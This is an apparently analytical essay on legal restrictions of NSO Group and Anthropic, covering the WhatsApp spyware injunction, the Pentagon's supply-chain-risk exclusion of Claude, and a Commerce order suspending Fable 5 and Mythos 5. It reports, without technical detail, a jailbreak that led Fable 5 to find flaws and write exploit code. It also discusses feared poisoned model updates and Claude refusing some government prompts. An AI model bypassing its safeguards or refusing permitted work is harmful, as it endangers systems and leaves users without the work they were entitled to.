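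NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and built an altered version of the app, which it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. The altered app sent messages through WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus on a target's phone. When WhatsApp blocked one method, NSO designed another. WhatsApp's lawyers counted three of these methods and told the court that NSO continued after the lawsuit began.

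In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled without a trial on liability that NSO had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. The law firm Pearl Cohen's *NSO Found Liable for Violating the U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* explains that NSO had also breached WhatsApp's terms of service, which forbid reverse engineering and sending harmful code.

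Whether NSO or its customers carried out the attacks is less clear than the result suggests. Security Affairs' *U.S. Court rules against NSO Group in WhatsApp spyware Lawsuit* quotes a passage of the 2024 ruling in which Hamilton described the clients as using the installation server and sending the files that led to infection. But in her 2025 order, she wrote that NSO itself used the altered app to install its software. WhatsApp's filings, made public in November 2024, help reconcile the two descriptions. According to WhatsApp, a customer typed in a phone number and pressed "Install", and NSO's system did the rest.

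So NSO ran the system and its customers chose the targets. Many AI companies have a similar arrangement, in which users type requests and the company's own computers carry them out. Such a company has more control than one that sells a program outright, and it can less easily blame the customer. PPC Land's *Court finds NSO Group liable for hacking WhatsApp users* interprets the 2024 ruling as rejecting the defence that only the government clients were responsible.

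NSO made its position worse by withholding evidence. Hamilton ordered it to produce the source code for Pegasus and held that restrictions under foreign law were no excuse, according to Davis Polk's *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, a summary by WhatsApp's lawyers. NSO argued that it only had to produce the code on one rented Amazon server, which Hamilton did not consider reasonable, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Says NSO Group Violated CFAA, Holds It Liable For Malware*. She imposed sanctions and treated the missing code as support for her finding that NSO had deliberately targeted servers in California.

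This is a sensible way to treat a party that controls the evidence, and a court could do the same to an AI developer that withheld its logs. It would not help against a developer that never ran the tests and so had nothing to withhold.

A jury then awarded WhatsApp the full $444,719 it had asked for in compensation, plus $167,254,000 in punitive damages, more than 376 times as much. Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. A higher ratio would have required "particularly egregious" conduct, and she thought courts had seen too few cases of unlawful electronic surveillance in the smartphone era to say whether NSO's conduct qualified. Courts will have just as few comparable cases when they hear the first big cases about AI agents, so judges may also cut large punitive awards there.

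### The four-factor test

WhatsApp also wanted a permanent injunction, meaning one that continues after the case ends. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2006, a plaintiff must show that

- it has suffered an irreparable injury,
- money would not make up for the injury,
- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order, and
- the order would not harm the public interest.

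Hamilton had to predict what NSO would do. She did not also have to predict who would win the case, as a judge considering a preliminary injunction must, because WhatsApp had already won on liability.

**Irreparable injury.** Hamilton relied mostly on NSO's own statements. Its chief executive had testified in August 2024 that NSO had working ways to install Pegasus. Asked whether NSO still put effort into getting around WhatsApp's security, Gazneli answered that "this is our business". NSO's lawyers acknowledged that it had never suggested Pegasus had stopped collecting WhatsApp messages. They argued that collecting them was now legal because Pegasus no longer used WhatsApp's servers to get into phones. But NSO would not explain how it collected the messages, and Hamilton agreed with WhatsApp that it was unfair to leave WhatsApp to find out for itself.

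WhatsApp's lawyers compared NSO to "a safecracker who still has all his tools". The comparison fairly summarizes the evidence, which covered NSO's capability, its record of returning after each of WhatsApp's fixes and its commercial reason to do so again. Few cases against AI developers would have this much evidence. A company that had one accident and fixed the cause would still have the capability, but it would have no record of repeating the harm and no commercial reason to do so.

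Hamilton also had to identify an injury to WhatsApp itself, not just to the people whose phones NSO had infected. She reasoned that WhatsApp sells privacy, so breaking its encryption damages its product. She deliberately treated the 1,400 targets as people about whom she knew nothing.

The judge thought money damages would not be enough, because NSO still had the software and the code it had taken, and WhatsApp might have to sue repeatedly. It would also be hard for WhatsApp to win back users who moved to a safer service, or to put a dollar value on losing them.

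On hardship, NSO argued that the injunction would put its "entire enterprise at risk" and could force it out of business. Hamilton cited an earlier decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the judge saw no hardship in being unable to develop software for illegal conduct. She added that even if she counted NSO's losses, she would also have to count the damage to WhatsApp's business, and that WhatsApp was free to refuse service to anyone. NSO's argument also hurt its case on the first factor, because if it could not survive without access to WhatsApp, it was likely to keep attacking it.

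Hamilton did not decide whether NSO would go bankrupt, and there were reasons to doubt it. As Meta points out, NSO's chief executive had confirmed in court that the company also looks for ways into phones through browsers, operating systems and other apps. In August 2026, NSO was still in business and fighting WhatsApp in court.

In the simple cost rule, C is the cost of restricting a harmless operator. Hamilton's approach gives little or no weight to profits from breaking the law, which makes C small for a company whose main product depends on hacking. C would be much larger for a general-purpose AI model, because most of its uses are lawful and a suspension would stop all of them.

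**The public interest and lawful uses.** NSO mainly argued in its defence that governments use Pegasus to catch criminals and terrorists. Its expert, Joshua Minkler, testified about how encryption hinders police investigations, based on his experience in Indiana. On cross-examination he conceded that he had never seen Pegasus in use and knew nothing about NSO's customers or their targets. He knew of its use against crime only from public sources such as newspapers.

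Much of NSO's evidence was under seal, so the company relied on press reports of good uses while asking Hamilton to ignore press reports of misuse. She refused to consider either. She also disregarded foreign governments' use of Pegasus, because the injunction would not apply to them. The only use left to consider was law enforcement within the United States, and she found no evidence that anyone had used Pegasus for that.

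Hamilton passes over foreign governments a little too quickly. They get Pegasus from NSO, so an order against NSO can deprive them of it even if the order exempts them by name. If Pegasus has prevented terrorist attacks abroad, losing it would be harmful. Hamilton could answer that she was asked about the public interest in the United States, and that NSO had offered no solid proof of the benefits.

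She therefore held only that NSO had failed to prove lawful uses, not that such uses are irrelevant. A company whose AI finds security flaws would have a stronger defence if its usage records showed that most customers were fixing flaws in their own systems. Refusing to show anyone those records would weaken the defence.

### The injunction and its enforcement

Hamilton granted the injunction in October 2025 but narrowed it. WhatsApp's draft covered all of Meta's platforms, and she limited it to WhatsApp because she had no evidence about the others. She removed a ban on using the platform for "illegal purposes", which only required NSO to obey the law. Creating new accounts is legal in itself, but she kept a ban on it because NSO had used accounts to prepare its attacks. She also ordered NSO to delete its code related to WhatsApp, but dropped a clause requiring it to certify compliance.

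She entered the final version on 12 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025). NSO appealed and asked her to suspend the order in the meantime, warning of "catastrophic" damage to its business, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025) reported that she refused in December because NSO had not made a "strong showing" that it would win on liability. The appeal covers liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had announced no decision by late 2026.

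In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. It said NSO had created test accounts and that someone using NSO's technology had sent malicious links to fewer than ten people, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon. One of the links imitated the website of the television network France 24.

Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. Contempt requires clear and convincing evidence, and WhatsApp relied on a single witness, Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta. Blaich stated that 23 new accounts had "technical and behavioral signatures" that Meta had previously linked to NSO, but he did not explain what the signatures were. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp feared revealing its methods would make it harder to catch spyware companies in future. Hamilton called this "a calculated risk".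 She found that WhatsApp had not proved a violation of the injunction, not that NSO had obeyed it. Another problem, according to *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking* (Dreid, 2026), was that the order banned NSO from making new accounts but not from using accounts it already had.

Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her worry is reasonable. Apple dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024 because it feared exposing its security methods. But it would be unfair to punish a company because its opponent's employee recognises secret signs of guilt, and such a rule would be easy to abuse. Courts can sometimes limit sensitive evidence to the judge and outside lawyers and experts, which protects the methods while letting someone test the evidence.

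An authority will face the same problem whenever it has to prove that a particular company's AI agents were behind an attack. Requiring inspections or regular reports in the original order would help. WhatsApp had to detect violations from the outside and then prove them to a higher standard than it had needed to win the case.

### Agency listing and court injunction compared

The Commerce Department restricted NSO because governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists and others. Hamilton excluded that subject and restricted NSO because of what it did to WhatsApp. So neither process publicly tested the accusation that most people care about, that NSO's customers spied on innocent people.

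Even so, each restriction was used to argue for the other. Hamilton cited the Entity List when she discussed the public interest, and Meta later cited NSO's defiance of the courts as a reason to keep it on the list. Hamilton's use of the listing is questionable, since she had just refused to consider unverified newspaper reports. The listing was an official finding, but the committee had applied a low standard of proof and had not published the underlying evidence. If courts treat agency findings about an AI company this way, a weak finding could gain credibility because a judge repeated it.

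The US Commerce Department restricted NSO sooner than the court did. It added the company to its Entity List two and a half years after the 2019 attack, while WhatsApp got an injunction six years after it sued. WhatsApp could have asked for a preliminary injunction sooner, but it would have lacked most of the evidence.

An agency that can act quickly may also choose not to act, so a company's absence from Commerce's blacklist is poor evidence that officials think it is safe. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A dispute over Megaspeed points to a similar problem. The Singapore data-centre firm is under investigation for allegedly smuggling AI chips to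 China, and denies wrongdoing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had agreed for months that it belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Commerce moved to list the company only in November 2026.

A judge has to rule on a case, but only if the right plaintiff brings it. Salvadoran journalists who said that NSO's spyware had infected their iPhones lost in October 2026 because they had not adequately alleged that NSO did anything wrong in California (Lyskawa, 2026, *Judge Axes Salvadoran Journalists' NSO Spying Suit*). WhatsApp, which had servers in California and could afford years of litigation, won an injunction, but it protects only WhatsApp. NSO can still attack phones through other companies' software unless those companies sue too. A claim for public nuisance, which concerns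 harm to the public at large, might support a broader order.

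## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and two opposite court rulings

The Entity List covers only foreign parties, so the US government used the law on government purchasing to restrict an American AI company, Anthropic, in early 2026. In March the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and excluded its Claude models from military work. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. A judge in California struck down the exclusion under one statute in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under another in September.

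The Pentagon was worried that Claude would refuse an order or stop working during an operation, not that it would do too much. Safeguards normally count in an operator's favour, but here the Pentagon treated them as part of the danger.

### The two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By Lin's account, the Pentagon did not regard those bans as a security risk at the time.

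In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

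On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

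Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March, under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. It contested the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, where companies have 60 days to petition against such an exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement in Lin's trial court in California.

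### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The National Law Review quotes the words of section 4713 that mattered most in court, and Lin quotes section 3252 in full.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
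|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | The design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation or maintenance of a national security system | The design, integrity or operation, among other things, of covered information technology |
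| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the technology's function, use or operation |

Both definitions cover a risk that someone "may" do these things, without setting a minimum probability. Both statutes require the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under section 3252, he must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Section 4713 ordinarily gives a company notice and a chance to respond before its exclusion, but the Secretary can shorten the procedure if there is an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth found there was.

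### The Pentagon's evidence

The Pentagon's case in California relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. His most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

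The Pentagon then dropped the claim. Michael repeated it in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that access to installed models was "not DoW's true concern". So the Pentagon, not Anthropic, operated the copies it was already using.

The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might deliver a new version of Claude that it had secretly "poisoned". But Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. Lin noted that the government had no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change. That doesn't prove they would find one, and the fear of a well-hidden change is not absurd. But the same fear applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any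 other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The Pentagon also pointed to past refusals by Claude. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix this, and nothing in the record indicates that the agency suspected malice. The incident still shows that a government user can encounter a refusal that nobody planned.

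Some of Claude's refusals come from its training, as Anthropic openly said. According to Lin, however, the two limits in the military contract were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a proposal from a December 2025 meeting, under which the Pentagon could call Anthropic in real time and ask for an exception to one of the limits. The proposal would have loosened the contract, so "approval role" is a slanted description of it. But a commander who has to call a supplier during an operation does depend on that supplier's answer.

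Another complaint concerned an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic submitted media reports that identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

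The rest of the memorandum was about trust. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court, the government also cited a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that some of the Pentagon's statements were "just straight up lies". The press published the message on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it cannot have been one of his reasons.

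### The rulings of March and April

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's and Hegseth's orders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her remark that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her order left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another supplier's product by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

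Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the judges considered it, but they refused on 8 April. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) called the legal questions, including what counts as a supply chain risk, "novel and difficult" and left them for later. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, mostly financial, but thought it worse to make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during an active conflict.

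Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the judges' order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, but the victory was only on timing. The judges compared the size of the two harms without estimating how likely Anthropic was to interfere with Claude, so they did not address whether the danger was real. They also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery.

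### Whether bad intent is needed

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacking by hostile parties, because it refers to an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or act "maliciously". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in a negotiation. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

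On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive, and he had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. They took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, which Katsas called a "certainty" rather than a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she was applying a different statute.

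Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should cover only manipulation that is similarly hostile or deceptive. A broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. The National Law Review gives examples of how far the majority's reading might go. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product.

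A change in wording supports the majority's reading. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" instead of the earlier law's "adversary" and "subvert", and judges usually assume that such a change is deliberate. But the majority's reading makes the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" almost redundant, since anyone who sabotages a product also manipulates it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

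The government's practical argument is stronger than its argument about wording. If software won't carry out a lawful order in combat, the supplier's good intentions don't help the soldiers. Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that has built its systems around one model can't replace it quickly if the supplier adds a third limit.

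These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons for calling a supplier a security threat. Sabotage works because the victim doesn't know about it, whereas a buyer who has read the limits in a contract can plan around them. If an openly stated limit is enough for a designation, other customers can learn almost nothing from the designation about whether the supplier is dangerous.

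### How much support the courts required

Both courts applied the usual deferential review of an agency's decision, and neither asked whether Anthropic would probably interfere with Claude. Judges are especially cautious about national security. Lin said that even "maximum deference" could not save the section 3252 designation, because the government had no "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage. An articulable basis is a low standard, close to reasonable suspicion.

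The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the exclusion and said that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted evidence that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, and that Claude had reportedly refused some government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. The government had already abandoned its claim about tampering with installed models, but the majority did not need that claim to uphold the exclusion.

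The courts differed less over how much proof they wanted than over what the Pentagon had to prove. There was almost no evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its product, but plenty that it shapes how Claude behaves, because every developer does that with its models and Anthropic had said so. At the hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of the models the Pentagon would buy instead.

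The courts also disagreed about less intrusive measures. Lin found that Hegseth's documents repeated the statute's wording without discussing any alternative, and that his six identical letters to congressional committees didn't discuss any either. The Pentagon later argued that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

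Pentagon regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael had written this one himself. The rule makes sense because an official who is losing an argument with a supplier is badly placed to judge whether that supplier is a threat.

The D.C. Circuit was more lenient toward the Pentagon. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Anthropic complained that the designation had branded it as a threat. The majority answered that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much, and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. That answer doesn't address lost business. The exclusion also stops other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon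 work, which ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have done.

### Retaliation and pretext

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for criticising it. To win a retaliation claim in Lin's court, a plaintiff has to show that

- the Constitution protects what it said,
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and
- the speech was a substantial motive for that response.

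The burden of proof then moves to the government, which must show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on every point. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the announcement. Michael's memorandum cited the company's public statements as a reason for distrust. Anthropic's limits had been in place throughout its work for the Pentagon, and the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion. It attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", and noted that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

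The ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority's explanation that this was a contract dispute, because Hegseth demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it stay silent. But the government weakened this explanation in California when it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the danger. A contract dispute also can't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes parts for the army should have no dealings with Anthropic. Lin had to judge those wider orders too. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which a contract dispute explains much more naturally.

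A reason is a pretext if officials give it to hide their real one. Courts normally take an agency's stated reasons at face value and look only at the record it compiled. But in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about the census, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an explanation that did not match what the record revealed about how officials had made the decision. Lin applied the same test, and four kinds of evidence persuaded her:

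- Hegseth announced the result on Friday 27 February, and Michael finished the justification the following Monday. In an earlier case the Supreme Court had accepted a decision that officials already favoured, but they had spent six weeks reconsidering it.
- The government changed its account of the danger during the lawsuit, from interference in the middle of an operation to tampering with updates.
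- Officials did not behave as though they feared sabotage. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here", and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.
- The orders by Trump and Hegseth went far beyond military systems, and the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

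Michael's email was not in the Pentagon's record. Lin admitted the email because the record already contained significant evidence of pretext, which is one of the few grounds on which a court may look beyond the record.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lin thought that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation because it treated Anthropic as essential. But a supplier can be both essential and risky, and dependence on a supplier makes its unreliability worse. A buyer may also keep negotiating with a company it distrusts to get better terms. However, it makes no sense to force a suspected saboteur to supply software for weapons and intelligence work, so the threat is evidence against the specific danger that section 3252 covers.

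Hostile remarks alone would not have been enough. In another 2026 case, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, upheld an executive order despite the hostile talking points that came with it, because the order had legitimate security grounds and the president would have issued it anyway. Lin found Anthropic's case different because the hostile language was in the orders themselves and she could find no legitimate security reason for their breadth.

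### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away a liberty or property interest. A company has a right to be considered for a government contract, though not to receive one. Officials who publicly label a company a threat and also remove that right generally owe it notice and a chance to answer. The D.C. Circuit had applied this rule on 18 August to Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". The government must first disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

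Lin followed that decision. Anthropic had known that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought a reply would have mattered because Michael had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, and the company could easily have corrected him. She also saw no urgency. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while other contractors had to stop using it.

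The D.C. Circuit majority held that a chance to object afterwards was enough, given the Pentagon's legitimate need to act quickly. According to Anthropic's later petition, the majority also treated the procedural shortfalls as harmless, because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This is hard to reconcile with the court's Hesai ruling five weeks earlier, in which it refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference.

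The majority's reading of section 4713 may explain the change. A hearing helps when the facts are in dispute, and Anthropic could have disproved the claim that it controlled installed models. But it could not have disputed that it trains Claude to refuse some requests. If such training alone makes a company a supply chain risk, a hearing can correct little except the choice of remedy. A broad definition therefore also weakens a company's procedural protection, because the government needs fewer facts that the company could contest.

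Objecting after the exclusion was also slow. On 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration.

### The litigation since September

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's announcement and granted a permanent injunction. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers. The National Law Review predicts that some will stop using it entirely, because it is unclear whether the ban covers accounting or personnel systems that only indirectly support a military contract.

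Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no legal question of broad significance. That claim is hard to accept, because two of the three judges adopted a definition that could cover ordinary software updates. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

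## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, after Amazon reported a jailbreak, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. The order was much broader than the Pentagon's exclusion, which only kept Claude out of military work.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

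Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic gave it only to selected companies to repair their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the government approved a list of 111 more organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, and the company named in news reports denied any ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

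On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before release. A source told CNN that officials had discussed banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft (Gold, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government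 had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

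At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not describe. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

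Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The department therefore used a power over exports to take the models away from Americans as well.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He lifted the order for both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

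According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These conditions are mild compared with a ban, but they also cover models that Anthropic had not yet built and that nobody had any evidence about.

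### The evidence against Fable 5

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. It had to infer the reason for the order from a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

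Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic did not deny this, but disputed its importance on three grounds:

- The technique was narrow. It unlocked one kind of behaviour, and thousands of hours of testing by Anthropic, government bodies and private firms had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.
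- The flaws that Anthropic saw in the demonstration were minor, simple and already known.
- Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and security staff use them for such work every day.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than a hundred security leaders and experts made a similar argument in an open letter, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

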